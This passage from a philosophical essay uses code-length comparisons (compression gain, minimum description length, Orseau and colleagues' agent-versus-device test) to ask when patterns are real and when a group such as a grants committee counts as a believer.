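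It would not help to say that the shorter of two patterns always wins. That would exclude Q in favour of A1, but it would also exclude A1 in favour of the first half of A2, which is only 100 MB long and tells us about a different part of D. We need to know whether two patterns carry the same information, and comparing how much each of them carries doesn't settle this. Information theorists have no agreed way of dividing up information like this in general, but Suñé and Martínez found a way around the problem. On their proposal, a pattern Q that carries information about D is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

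- K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P), and
- K(P) < K(Q).

The first line means that someone who already has P gains nothing from also having Q. The second breaks ties, since otherwise two patterns with the same information could each make the other dispensable. A pattern is real if it carries information about some data set and is not dispensable for that data set.

Q now fails the repaired definition, because A1 is shorter and contains all of Q's information about D. A1 and A both still meet it. A contains all the information in A1 and more, but it is longer, so it does not make A1 dispensable. The definition therefore allows patterns within patterns, as rainforest realism should.

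One difficulty is that the first line requires exact equality. If Q shortened the description of D by a single bit, Q would count as indispensable, even if it took a million bits to state. Anyone who applies the test to a real group will need to check whether a pattern saves more bits than it takes to state, which is what compression gain measures.

Suñé and Martínez also give two reasons for not using the best two-part description, a model plus its exceptions. It captures all the regularities in the data at once, but scientists often want to know about only one. It may also treat as noise something they care about. In the worm *C. elegans*, about a tenth of the genome contains short runs of the letters A and T that recur roughly every ten letters. The interval is probably ten rather than twenty partly by accident, but geneticists study the whole pattern, including its accidental features,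 because it seems to keep inserted genes from being silenced. Total code length is the right measure for ranking complete descriptions of a group, while K(D|P,Q) measures what one pattern contributes.

### McAllister's case against any dividing line

McAllister doubts that any test could separate real patterns from spurious ones. He treats data as the sum of a pattern and a remainder. For instance, oceanographers attribute a difference of about 20 km in sea-surface height between the equator and the poles to the Earth's rotation. They attribute a difference of about 150 m between Iceland and Sri Lanka to unevenness in the Earth's gravity, and one of about 0.2 m between the two ends of the Panama Canal to factors such as tides, currents and winds. Each pattern is noise to someone studying another. Since we can subtract any pattern from the data and call the remainder noise, we can divide the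 data in infinitely many ways.

He argues that a test for real patterns could not assume that we already know what the world contains, and could not depend on our own choices, such as a decision to ignore any pattern with more than 10% noise. He thinks the third condition in the 2007 definition breaks both requirements. It refers to what is physically possible, and so relies on current physics. He also says it allows only one real pattern per data set, which he regards as a matter of convenience. This second complaint is hard to reconcile with the example of the random strings, in which A, A1 and Q all pass, which suggests that the condition is, if anything, too permissive.

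He objects to projectibility because no pattern ever simply fails to show up in new data. Suppose that a pattern fits one data set with 20% noise and the next with 35%. Even if we say that it did not project, we have learned only that it is noisier than we thought. To call it unreal, we would have to treat 20% as a threshold, and he sees no reason why a pattern's reality should depend on that number. He also asks us to imagine a data set containing every observation that scientists will ever make. The order in which they made those observations could hardly determine which patterns in it are real.

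This is a reasonable objection to a fixed noise level, but a comparison of code lengths doesn't use one. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, a 100-bit rule stopped saving anything at about 32% exceptions. That figure follows from the length of the rule and the size of the record, so nobody had to choose it. An investigator still has to choose which rival description to use, and defend that choice.

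McAllister's argument against economy of description is more elaborate.

1. Suppose that a structure in the world causes a pattern P in some data, and that another pattern Q is bogus, in that nothing causes it.
2. P happens to give the shortest description of the data, so economy correctly identifies P as the real pattern.
3. The noise around P comes from other causes. We now replace them with new ones, while the original structure goes on producing P.
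4. By choosing the new causes carefully, we can make the noise whatever we like. In particular, we can make Q the best way to compress the new data.
5. Economy now identifies Q as real and P as unreal, although P has the same cause as before.

Suppose a committee dislikes spending, so it rejects costly proposals and approves cheap ones. The bogus rule is that it rejects odd-numbered agenda items and approves even-numbered ones. Half of all proposals are costly, whatever their number, so the two rules disagree half the time. Each rule takes 50 bits to state. In the first 1,000 votes, the spending rule is wrong 10% of the time, at random, and the rule and its exceptions together take 519 bits. The agenda rule is wrong half the time, and the same total is 1,050 bits.

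Lobbyists then arrive who want the committee to reject odd-numbered items and approve even-numbered ones. They get their way in four-fifths of the cases where the two rules disagree, and the committee always votes as predicted when the rules agree. Over the next 1,000 votes, the spending rule has 40% exceptions and takes 1,021 bits, while the agenda rule has 10% and takes 519. The ranking has reversed, as McAllister says it can, even though the committee dislikes spending as much as before.

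But the agenda rule is no longer bogus in the second record, because the lobbyists cause the pattern it describes. McAllister's fourth step requires noise that follows Q closely, which is itself a regularity that random interference would almost never produce. If the interference made every vote a coin toss, the chance that the agenda rule would save 481 bits, as it does here, would be at most 1 in 2⁴⁸¹.

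The spending rule also remains useful in the second record. Someone who uses both rules has no exceptions to list where the rules agree, and has to list exceptions in 20% of the 500 cases where they disagree, which takes 361 bits. Stating the two rules takes another 100 bits, for a total of 461, compared with 519 for the agenda rule alone (ignoring the few bits it takes to say which rule has priority). By the test that Suñé and Martínez propose, the committee's dislike of spending is therefore still a real pattern. In the fifth step, McAllister assumes that only the best single compressor counts as real, which the repaired definition doesn't require.

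His argument is even weaker against a test that only compares descriptions of fixed data. The two sets of votes are different data, so one description can do better on the first set and another on the second without contradiction. The argument does show that how well a description does on one record is weak evidence about a lasting trait of the group. To say that the committee has a belief, and not just that belief talk summarised last year's votes, we need to test the description on further votes. If it then does worse on one set, we should be slow to conclude that the belief has gone, since new causes may be hiding its effects.

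### If every pattern is real

McAllister himself concludes that all patterns are real. He argues that the world causes every part of the data, so any component we pick out must have causes, even if we don't know them. In support, he notes that noise often turns out to be informative. Astronomers who studied the spectra of stars from the ground used to disregard the lines that atmospheric ozone left in their data. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to find out how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

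The example shows that some noise contains patterns that nobody has looked for, but not that every component we could write down has its own cause. If seven people attend a meeting, we can write the attendance as 100 minus 93, but nothing brought 100 people there and nothing sent 93 away. Likewise, we could subtract the digits of a telephone directory from a record of sea levels and call the directory a pattern in the sea. The causes of the sea levels explain the total, but the directory is a component only because we chose it. Code length distinguishes the directory from the ozone lines, because having the directory doesn't shorten any description of the sea.

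If McAllister were right, the objection that patterns count as real too easily would again apply in full, since every belief that anyone attributed to a traffic jam would correspond to a real pattern. A defender of the reply could then stop using the word "real" and only compare the lengths of descriptions, since some descriptions of the jam would still be shorter than others.

Andersen, in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, also accepts a very large number of patterns, but for a different reason. Critics invent perverse examples, such as every third car that passes an intersection, or the tip of someone's nose together with a distant mountain, and argue that if these count as patterns, the definition must be wrong. Andersen compares this to learning chess and pointing out that the rules allow you to lose on purpose, which is true but isn't a fault in the rules. She thinks the definition should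 only specify what it is to be a pattern, and that we should look to scientific practice to learn which patterns are worth using.

She defines a pattern as a set of conditions for identifying its instances, together with a tolerance for noise or error, such that someone could check for it and, at least sometimes, get a definite yes or no. The definition doesn't mention compression, because she regards compressibility as a useful sign of a pattern but not as what makes something a pattern. Some patterns, she says, are like fingerprints, which we can recognise again even though we have to specify every detail. But if a fingerprint appears twice in the same records, the second entry can refer back to the first, which makes the records compressible. Data set D, which contains the same random string twice, is the simplest example.

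Andersen expects perverse patterns to fail when people try to do something with them. A science's patterns must fit together, which she calls cohesion. For example, ecologists can reason from the number of predators to the number of prey because equations connect the two. The patterns of one science must also connect with those of others, which she calls coherence. Systematically perverse alternatives tend to depend on ordinary patterns, as a filter depends on the photograph it distorts.

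These norms would help us judge talk of collective belief. If someone says that a swarm of accounts "thinks" a rumour is true, we can ask whether this connects with anything else, such as what the swarm wants or how it responds to evidence. But cohesion comes in degrees, and Andersen offers no way to measure it. Two people who disagree about whether an attribution connects with enough else could still compare how many bits it saves.

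### Simple interpretations and screened-off details

Millhouse (2021), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, argues that the practice of data scientists undermines Dennett's usual justification for real patterns, which treats a high-level model as a compressed version of a system's fine-grained behaviour. In *Really Real Patterns*, he proposes a different criterion, that the more complex an interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The Santa Fe Institute illustrated this with an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with considering another's social perspective. The researchers wanted to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data.

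Interpreting a traffic jam as playing chess shows why this is needed. With a table that pairs each successive state of the jam with a move in a famous game, the jam would "play" every move correctly. But if the game has 80 moves and each takes about five bits to specify, the table needs at least 400 bits, as many as a plain list of the moves, because the table itself contains the whole game. For the same reason, anyone who describes a crowd as a believer should count the bits needed to specify which movements by which people amount to the crowd acting on its belief.

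In *Emerging into the rainforest*, Franklin and Robertson (2024) use probabilities instead of program lengths. They argue that something made of smaller parts can deserve a place in the rainforest even if science can fully explain it in terms of those parts, but it must figure in a higher-level regularity that is novel and screens off lower-level details.

Water in a kettle illustrates screening off. Let B be the fact that the water is at 100°C, A the fact that it boils, and L a full description of how its molecules are moving. The molecules certainly matter, so P(A|L) > P(A). But once we know the temperature, further details about the molecules make almost no difference:

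P(A|B and L) ≈ P(A|B).

The equality is usually approximate, because the regularity may fail for rare arrangements of the parts, as when debris destroys a glider in the Game of Life. The condition still excludes some candidates. Total cholesterol, for instance, does not screen off the details, because the risk of heart disease depends on the kind of cholesterol.

A committee could meet this condition. Suppose a central bank's committee raises interest rates 90% of the time after announcing that inflation is too high. The members' private opinions influenced the announcement. If the figure stays near 90% whatever the members privately think, the announced view screens off their opinions. If the figure drops to 50% whenever the chair has private doubts, the announced view does not screen them off, and predicting the decision requires looking at the members as well.

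The condition also explains what is wrong with some notorious examples. To find out where the centre of Dennett's lost socks will be tomorrow, one has to locate every sock again and recalculate, so nothing screens off the individual socks. The same goes for a trout-turkey, which philosophers define as an object made up of one trout and one turkey. One could always find a function that fits its past movements, but Ross had already observed that such functions do not project into the future.

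Novelty is a requirement separate from screening off. If two stars that orbit each other travel together around a black hole, their centre of mass is enough to calculate their joint path, so their individual orbits are screened off. But the pair follows the same law of gravity as each star, so Franklin and Robertson do not count it as a further object. By contrast, the tobacco mosaic virus makes tobacco leaves mottle, which the amino acids in its proteins cannot do by themselves.

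Franklin and Robertson believe that screening off underlies compressibility, and their condition has the same form as the one Suñé and Martínez use. Franklin and Robertson require that L add nothing to the prediction of A once we know B, while Suñé and Martínez require that Q add nothing to the description of D once we have P. So an investigator who doesn't know how to estimate K can look at probabilities instead, which are much easier to estimate from a record of a group's decisions.

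### Several lines of evidence

Ladyman puts more weight on whether a pattern shows up in different kinds of data. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain evidence from rocks and fossils, but the theory was widely accepted only after magnetic data came in from the ocean floor. The mathematician Henri Poincaré came to accept atoms because different methods of counting them gave matching results. Ladyman thinks people and social structures can count as real in the same way. The Game of Life cannot illustrate this, because the grid is the only source of evidence about its gliders.

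McAllister mentions this idea briefly and cites his earlier papers criticising it. But it offers some protection against his rearranged causes. The lobbyists made the agenda rule fit the committee's votes, but they would have had to do much more to make it also fit the committee's budgets, letters and choice of staff. A dislike of spending would probably show up in all of these.

Code length can take account of this if we treat several records as a single data set. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe a firm as believing that fuel will become more expensive, and this description saves 60 bits on each of three records: its pricing decisions, its investments and its lobbying. Using the description for only one record adds 40 bits overall, but using it for all three saves 80 because we only have to state the belief once. If an observer invented an attribution to fit the prices alone, it would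 probably need additions to cover the investments and the lobbying, and each addition would take more bits.

### Which language, and which data?

All of these comparisons depend on the language used to write the descriptions. Changing the language can alter K by up to a fixed amount, which is negligible for a 600 MB string but could be larger than the whole bit map for a record of 200 votes. A language could even include a single command that prints last Tuesday's traffic, and in that language the day's record would have almost no complexity. Petersen considers whether this makes the approach arbitrary and concludes that the bias is negligible if the underlying machine is small enough.

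When describing groups, the main danger is using a language that makes belief descriptions too short. In the earlier example, describing the swarm as a believer took 386 bits and the reposting rule took 356. A language with built-in commands for "believes" and "wants" would save 40 bits, cutting the belief description to 346 and making it the shorter of the two. In the other version of the example, where the swarm reacted to moderators, the belief description had a gain of 406 bits, which a 40-bit shift could not reverse. Investigators should therefore choose a language before they look at the data, and disregard any gain small enough for another reasonable language to undo.

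The definitions also depend on which data sets are allowed. If any random string P is written out twice, P is a real pattern in the result under both the original and the repaired definition. Suñé and Martínez respond that such definitions are only interesting if the data are *bona fide*, meaning that they come from empirical research. They leave it to others to say exactly what this requires.

A selective record of a real group is harder to exclude than invented data. Someone who wanted to show that a crowd believed the exit was to the west could record only the minutes when it moved west. All the observations would be genuine, and the description would fit them perfectly. To prevent this, investigators would have to decide in advance which people to observe, for how long and in what detail, and then include everything those decisions cover. They would also need to test rival descriptions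 against the same record. If the data consist only of a committee's final votes, for instance, investigators cannot test how well a description of its members predicts their speeches.

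## From real pattern to believer: which descriptions must belief talk beat?

Not every real pattern is a believer. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to describe centuries of planetary positions in a few lines, but nobody concludes that the planets have beliefs. *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation* (Champagne, 2013) also uses astronomy, to defend belief talk against Churchland, who could object that describing someone in terms of beliefs leaves out most of the facts. Champagne answers that astronomers leave out most of the facts too, so this can't be what is wrong with beliefs.

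That seems right, but it defends beliefs by giving them the same status as orbits. To find out whether a group is a believer or merely behaves regularly, we have to compare the belief description with stronger rivals than the bit map.

### Three rivals

The bit map is the easiest description for belief talk to beat. If a belief description is shorter than the bit map, the group's behaviour contains a pattern, but so does a traffic jam's. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett requires only that a description be shorter than the bit map, and Champagne also compares belief talk only with the bit map.

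A stronger rival is the best group-level description that doesn't mention beliefs, such as a habit or an equation. If the belief description is shorter than that, the words "believes" and "wants" help compress the group's behaviour. Dennett was considering this kind of rival when he disqualified the lectern, though the philosopher Mark Richard doubted that he had succeeded in excluding it. Dennett replied in *Get Real* (1994) that no single successful prediction counts for much. He put more weight on the fact that an observer who assumes a person is rational can generate as many predictions as they like, without learning a separate law for each, and most of them will come true. He granted that some enormous list of physical conditions would give the same predictions, but such a list also exists for "is a herbivore", and herbivores are real. The list is too long to compete with the belief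 description on code length, though a short rule that gave the same predictions could.

The third rival is the best description of the group's individual members. Even if belief talk about a group is useful, the beliefs might belong to its members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can deny that such talk is mere metaphor without accepting that a collective mind has the beliefs. The Manhattan Project is a disputed case. Carol Rovane treated it as an interesting case of group agency, because members of its teams often deliberated from the point of view of the whole project. According to a review of Huebner's *Macrocognition*, Huebner disagrees because he thinks the scientists' behaviour resulted from an organisation that served the goals of one man, J. Robert Oppenheimer. The reviewer says Huebner generally assumes that we may posit a mental state only if it explains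 something that nothing else already explains.

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) attributes to List and Pettit the view that one cannot predict facts about a group agent from facts about its members. They infer this partly from the fact that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and the paper argues that the inference is invalid. A defender of collective belief who relies on code length can make a weaker claim. Even if someone who knew all the members' views could predict every group decision, stating those views might take more bits than stating the group's.

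For people as well as groups, a description of beliefs must beat a description of the parts. A person passes this test easily, because a description of her neurons would be vastly longer than a description of her beliefs, so we don't deny that she has beliefs on the ground that her neurons explain what she does. The test is much harder for a group such as a committee, because a description of its members can use beliefs and desires too, and so can be short.

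None of these philosophers makes all three comparisons on the same record or counts the bits in each. Doing both extends their work, and an invented example shows how.

### One thousand decisions

Suppose a charity's grants committee makes 1,000 yes/no decisions, with the two answers about equally common, so the bit map takes 1,000 bits. One observer describes the committee as wanting to fund projects that will last, and as believing whatever the application files suggest about each project's prospects. This model takes 200 bits to state and gets 5% of the decisions wrong. Another observer notices that the committee usually approves applicants who have had a grant before and rejects everyone else. This rule takes 60 bits and gets 12% wrong. Both observers can consult the files, so the bits in the files don't count towards the length of either description.

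The formula for H(p) gives 286 bits for the belief model's exceptions and 529 for the habit rule's. The totals are 486 and 589 bits, so the belief model's description is shorter by about 103 bits. With the same error rates but a different number of decisions, the habit rule's description can be the shorter one.

| Decisions | Bit map | Habit rule | Belief model | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 113 | 229 | bit map |
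| 200 | 200 | 166 | 257 | habit rule |
| 400 | 400 | 272 | 315 | habit rule |
| 576 | 576 | 365 | 365 | tie |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 589 | 486 | belief model |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,707 | 1,632 | belief model |

The belief model takes 140 more bits to state than the habit rule but saves about 0.243 bits per decision because it is more accurate, so it gives a shorter total description only after about 576 decisions. It becomes shorter than the bit map after about 281. With a record of 400 decisions, anyone who compared the belief model only with the bit map would credit the committee with beliefs, even though the habit rule describes those decisions in fewer bits.

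This doesn't mean that the committee acquires beliefs at its 577th decision. On a short record, the belief model can do worse than its rivals because there is too little behaviour to make up for the length of the model's own description. We should then say that the record doesn't justify belief talk, not that the committee has no beliefs. A committee that makes one decision a week needs about eleven years to make 576, while a group of software agents might make that many in an hour. For slow groups, it would help to add other behaviour to the record, such as the questions the committee asks applicants and the reasons it gives them.

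The group belief model must also be compared with a description of the members. Suppose there are seven members, and that describing what each looks for in an application takes 70 bits and stating the voting rule takes 20. If this description is wrong only 3% of the time, its total for 1,000 decisions is 704 bits, 218 more than the group belief model's. But the member-level description is more accurate, so if the record continued, its total would be the smaller one after about 3,370 decisions. A longer record can therefore weaken the case for collective belief as well as strengthen it.

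But members also leave, and each new member adds 70 bits to the member-level description. That description saves only 0.092 bits per decision over the group belief model, so if a new member joins more often than about once every 760 decisions, and the committee's goal stays the same, it never becomes the shorter of the two. This gives some support to the idea that an institution can hold a view of its own, since the view may outlast the people who first held it.

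### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett arrived at a similar requirement without using information theory. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993), he proposed what he calls the unity condition, under which intentional concepts are legitimate only when they "conceptually unify episodes which are otherwise disparate". Bennett thought Dennett often relied on this idea but never included it in his official view, and that including it would have kept him from counting thermostats as believers.

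Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* argues that we should reject as false the intentional account of a thermostat, which says that it wants the room to be at 68 degrees and does what it thinks will achieve this. A single mechanism closes the thermostat's switch whenever the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens it whenever the temperature rises to 70. This covers everything that the beliefs and desires were supposed to explain.

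An animal might find food by running, climbing, digging and swimming, and respond to many different sights, smells and sounds. The situations it responds to needn't share any one sensory feature, only evidence that it can do something to get food. Its movements have in common only that they are likely to get it food. An observer who describes the animal as wanting food can predict that it will go after a rabbit, even without knowing whether it will dig or run. But if a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, that one rule covers all the behaviour, and we have no reason to mention what it wants.

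Putting numbers on the example shows the likeness to compression. Suppose the first animal has 30 ways of getting food, and describing the trigger and movement for each takes 40 bits. Listing them all takes 1,200 bits. If describing the animal as wanting food and recognising the signs of it takes 300 bits, the belief description saves 900. The sea creature has only one rule, so a belief description would probably be longer. For the grants committee, it depends on how the committee decides. Evidence that a project will last might be a set of accounts, a site visit or a letter from a landlord. These have little else in common, so a belief description could be shorter than a list of them. But if the committee approved every application that an assessor had scored above 70, that rule would describe its decisions without mentioning beliefs.

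Bennett answered two objections that also bear on groups. Donald Davidson took him to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that it matters whether such a mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. Dennett took the same view of real patterns. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still want to catch them. Bennett agreed that it could, if many different clues set off that one movement. A committee that only votes yes or no can therefore meet the condition, provided the reasons for its votes are varied enough.

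Bennett's unity condition counts mechanisms rather than bits, so it is not quite a rule about length. It gives priority to a single mechanical rule whenever one covers the same behaviour. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (Bennett, 1990), he also denies that talk of animal minds is just a compact way of recording behaviour, because that would require equations with mental states on one side and behaviour on the other, and he says there are none. A compact description can do without such equations if it lists its exceptions. But Bennett also argues that beliefs must help to explain behaviour, which they couldn't do if they only summarised it.

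Bennett's example of Joe shows that a shorter description need not support predictions. Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows that have ward systems. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is much shorter than a list of forty names, but it gives us no reason to expect that he will hate the next such city. In practice, anyone who found such a match would suspect a common cause, but Bennett stipulates that there isn't one.

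He therefore also requires that an animal's many ways of getting food be more than a coincidence. Evolution could ensure this by preserving mechanisms because they get food, and a designer could by building them in for that purpose. Learning could too, since an animal that wants food and can learn from experience will pick up new ways of getting it. Groups can meet this condition in similar ways. For example, the charity's founders may have written its procedures so that it would fund lasting projects, or the committee may change its procedures when projects fail. In either case, we have some reason to expect the belief model to work for kinds of application the committee hasn't yet seen.

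### How large a gain is enough?

A lead of a few bits is weak evidence that belief talk improves the description. If we treat shorter models as likelier in advance, halving the probability for each extra bit, a three-bit lead gives odds of 8 to 1 and a ten-bit lead gives about 1,000 to 1. Even ten bits may be too few, though, because a different choice of language shifted the comparison by 40 bits in the swarm example.

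A small lead can also come from leaving something out. Suppose the chair makes all the grant decisions and the other members go along. Describing the chair's beliefs and goals takes 200 bits, and saying that the committee follows the chair takes another 10. Attributing the same beliefs and goals to the committee instead saves those 10 bits, but only by omitting who decides. This saving is no reason to think the committee has beliefs of its own. A gain should therefore be too large to come from such an omission or from a change of language.

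The saving per decision is a better measure of how much of a believer a group is than the total saving, which grows with the record. In the example, the belief model's lead over the habit rule is 103 bits after 1,000 decisions and about 1,075 after 5,000, although the committee hasn't changed. Leaving aside the bits needed to state the models, the habit rule needs 0.529 bits per decision and the belief model 0.286, so belief talk removes about 46% of the uncertainty that the habit rule leaves. We can still use the total to judge how confident to be that belief talk helps.

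That saving can be large or small, so belief plausibly comes in degrees. Bennett accepts this for the unity condition. On his view, there is no genuine belief if a single mechanism produces the behaviour, and belief talk is fully justified if thousands of mechanisms do. Between these extremes, he says, it is "permissible but not very good". Dennett regards belief as an ideal that every actual believer falls short of. He compares the borderline cases to an FM tuner that can receive only one station, since engineers don't worry about whether such a device is really a tuner.

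They disagree more about the bottom of the scale. In *True Believers*, Dennett treats the thermostat as a very poor believer and imagines improving it step by step. At first it has so little connection with heat that the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then gives it an eye to see people shivering, an ear to hear them say how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. Later it chooses its own fuel and finds the cheapest reliable supplier. Each addition makes it harder to interpret the device as controlling anything but the temperature of a room.

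If we measure belief by code length, it can come in degrees without the original thermostat having any. The belief description of that thermostat is no shorter than the rule about 66 and 70 degrees. Each sense or skill we add to the device lengthens the list of mechanical rules while the goal stays the same, and at some point the belief description becomes shorter. Groups can differ in how much of their behaviour the belief description shortens, as well as in how much length it saves. A committee might act on beliefs when it awards grants but follow fixed habits in everything else, and we could then call it a believer about grants but not in general.

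### Short descriptions that take too long to use

Code length doesn't measure how long a description takes to run. Dennett notes that predictions from physics are more reliable than predictions from design, which are more reliable than predictions from beliefs, but that the extra reliability usually requires an impractical amount of computation. For people, leaving out running time hardly affects the comparison, because a physical description of someone would have to include the state of all their particles and so would be enormous as well as slow.

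The two can conflict in the Game of Life. Suppose that a starting arrangement takes only 500 bits to state and grows, after a great many ticks, into a machine that plays thousands of games of chess. The arrangement and the Game of Life's rule together reproduce every chess move without error. Describing the machine as wanting to win would take far more than 500 bits just to list the exceptions, so it would be the longer description, even though it would be the only way to predict the next move in time.

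If we exclude slow rival descriptions, we need a time limit, and whether the machine has beliefs may then depend on how fast our computers are. Leonid Levin proposed a compromise, a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so that each doubling of the time adds one bit. This makes little difference here, because updating 10 trillion cells 300,000 times takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, which adds only about 61 bits.

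I think we should count the slow description when we ask whether belief talk is the shortest account of the behaviour, but not when we ask which account to use. In the Game of Life example, the chess player's goals are then indispensable in practice, although a shorter description exists. Some interpretivists will find that hard to accept, since successful prediction was their reason for attributing beliefs. The problem is less likely to arise for committees, because nobody can write down the starting state of seven people in 500 bits. It could arise for a large group of simple programs, whose rules might be very short but slow to simulate. An investigator of such a group should report running times alongside code lengths, and say whether the result depends on excluding slow descriptions.

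## How the compression gain can be measured

The bit counts in the grants committee example are made up. To test a real group, an investigator has to calculate bit counts from a record of what the group did, and it isn't obvious how many bits a description such as "wants to fund projects that will last" takes. AI researchers have worked on much the same problem because they want to know when it makes sense to say that a program has a goal. Most of their methods are for single systems, but an investigator can adapt them to groups.

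### From forecasts to bits

Any description that assigns probabilities to events has a code length. This is the sum of −log₂ q over the events that happened, where q is the probability the description gave each one in advance. If a description gives the expected result of each of ten yes-or-no votes a probability of 90%, and all ten go as expected, the results take about 1.5 bits to record instead of 10. Qin and Zhang (2026) point out in *Agentic System as Compressor* that arithmetic coding, a standard data compression method, turns such forecasts into an actual message less than two bits longer than this sum. Machine-learning researchers already score language models with the sum, which they call log loss.

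This leaves out the bits needed to state the description itself. Under the principle of minimum description length, an investigator adds them and prefers the description with the smallest total. A common rule is to add ½ log₂ n bits for each number in the model that is fitted to the data, where n is the number of observations. For 1,000 decisions that is about 5 bits per number, because more bits would state the number more precisely than 1,000 decisions can determine it.

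An investigator can also avoid counting the bits needed to state the rule separately by using a model that updates its probabilities after each move. Suppose a system has four possible moves and the model starts by giving each a probability of 1/4. Once the system has made the same move n times and no other, the model gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4). The first move takes 2 bits to encode, the second 1.3, the third 1 and the tenth 0.4. Ten identical moves take 8.2 bits, compared with 20 for the bit map, and those 8.2 bits are in effect the bits needed to learn the rule.

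Qin and Zhang measure what one component of an AI system contributes by subtracting the average code length with the component from the average without it, keeping everything else as fixed as possible. The same subtraction could measure what beliefs add to a model of a group's habits. But the result can depend on whether habits or beliefs enter the model first. If both explain some of the same decisions, the reduction in code length for those decisions is counted toward whichever was added first.

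### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison between stances into a calculation. An observer describes a device by stating how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent by stating its goal. They begin with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws are the simpler description of a falling stone, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat can be described about equally simply as a device ("if it is too cold, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the room near the chosen temperature"). The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can choose a good move from the position on the board without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go",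 is very short.

The Go example slightly overstates how much we compress the network's behaviour by describing its goal. The network doesn't always find the best move, so a complete description must also list its departures from best play, and nobody can calculate what best play is. We can measure the compression gain this way only where an observer can find out which actions would serve the goal.

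In the formal version, a system receives an input and returns an output at each step. A device is any rule that gives probabilities for the next output, based on what has happened so far. To describe the system as an agent, the observer states a goal and works out which outputs would best achieve it. The agent then picks one of the best outputs with probability 1 − ε and some other output with probability ε, so it can make mistakes.

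The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which goal to consider, so Orseau and colleagues average over all of them. If x is the series of inputs and y the series of outputs, the two averages, or mixtures, are

M_device(y|x) = Σ w_d × P(y|x, device d)

M_agent(y|x) = Σ w_u × P(y|x, goal u)

where the weights w in each mixture add up to 1. A mixture takes at most log₂(1/w) bits more than any single member of it with weight w. With 1,024 equally weighted devices, for example, the mixture needs at most ten bits more than the best of them, which is also what it would take to say which device that is. The weights therefore do the work of model bits.

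The observer starts by treating "agent" and "device" as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent|x, y) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

The odds in favour of an agent are then M_agent/M_device. The logarithm of these odds is

log₂(M_agent/M_device) = (−log₂ M_device) − (−log₂ M_agent).

The right-hand side is the code length of the outputs under the device mixture minus their code length under the agent mixture, which is the compression gain of the agent description over the device description. An observer who assigned agents a lower prior probability would subtract a fixed number of bits from this gain.

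### A triangle in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a simulation where a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They chose the triangle's paths themselves, then calculated whether each path looked more like the work of an agent or a device.

Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and the cell in front of it, which may be a wall, empty or one of the four balloons. Four moves and six kinds of cell make 24 contexts, and a deterministic device is a table with one move for each context. There are 4²⁴ such tables, or about 10¹⁴, so picking one out takes 48 bits. The mixture needs fewer bits on short paths because it applies the learning rule above separately to each context, and so uses bits only for contexts the triangle meets.

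Described as an agent, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons, and specifying which one takes 2 bits. The program finds the shortest routes to that balloon from every cell and counts any move off those routes as an error. The results below are converted to bits from the paper's nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Path | Device description | Agent description | Bits saved by the agent description |
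|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | −28 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | 10 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 | 17 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 29 | 66 | −37 |
| Makes for the magenta balloon, then changes to the green one | 93 | 44 | 49 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | −4 |

The figures for the wall-following path are inconsistent. The two code lengths favour the device description by 37 bits, but the probability in the same table favours it by 25 bits.

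The inefficient trip to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because a triangle with no goal would be unlikely to reach it. When the triangle changed its target balloon, an agent description with a fixed goal took 133 bits, 40 more than the device description. Orseau and colleagues then let the goal change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), which reduced the total to 44 bits. If the goal never changes, allowing for changes adds at most about ten bits over 1,000 steps. Committees change their aims too, so a fair belief description of a committee should allow for this.

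On the random path, Bayes' rule gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. But each step has four possible moves, so the bit map for 100 steps takes only 200 bits, fewer than either description. The 92% means only that the device description is slightly better than the other, though both are poor. Anyone who uses this method on a group should report the bit map as well.

The comparison also favours the agent description in one respect, because it uses a map of the whole grid that isn't counted in its length, while the device can't detect anything past the next cell. A device with a longer range might have done better on the path to the magenta balloon, where the agent description was only ten bits shorter.

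### If any program may compete

No general procedure can compute K, which is one reason Orseau and colleagues used a small set of devices and only four goals. Ideally, they would include every program as a possible device and give a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. This weighting is the universal prior of Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory. With it, the mixture soon predicts almost as well as the best program it contains.

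However, one of these programs is an interpreter for agents, which takes a goal as input, works out the best action and performs it. Putting this interpreter in front of an agent description turns it into a device description. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the agent description can therefore be at most about 500 bits shorter than the best device description, even after a million decisions.

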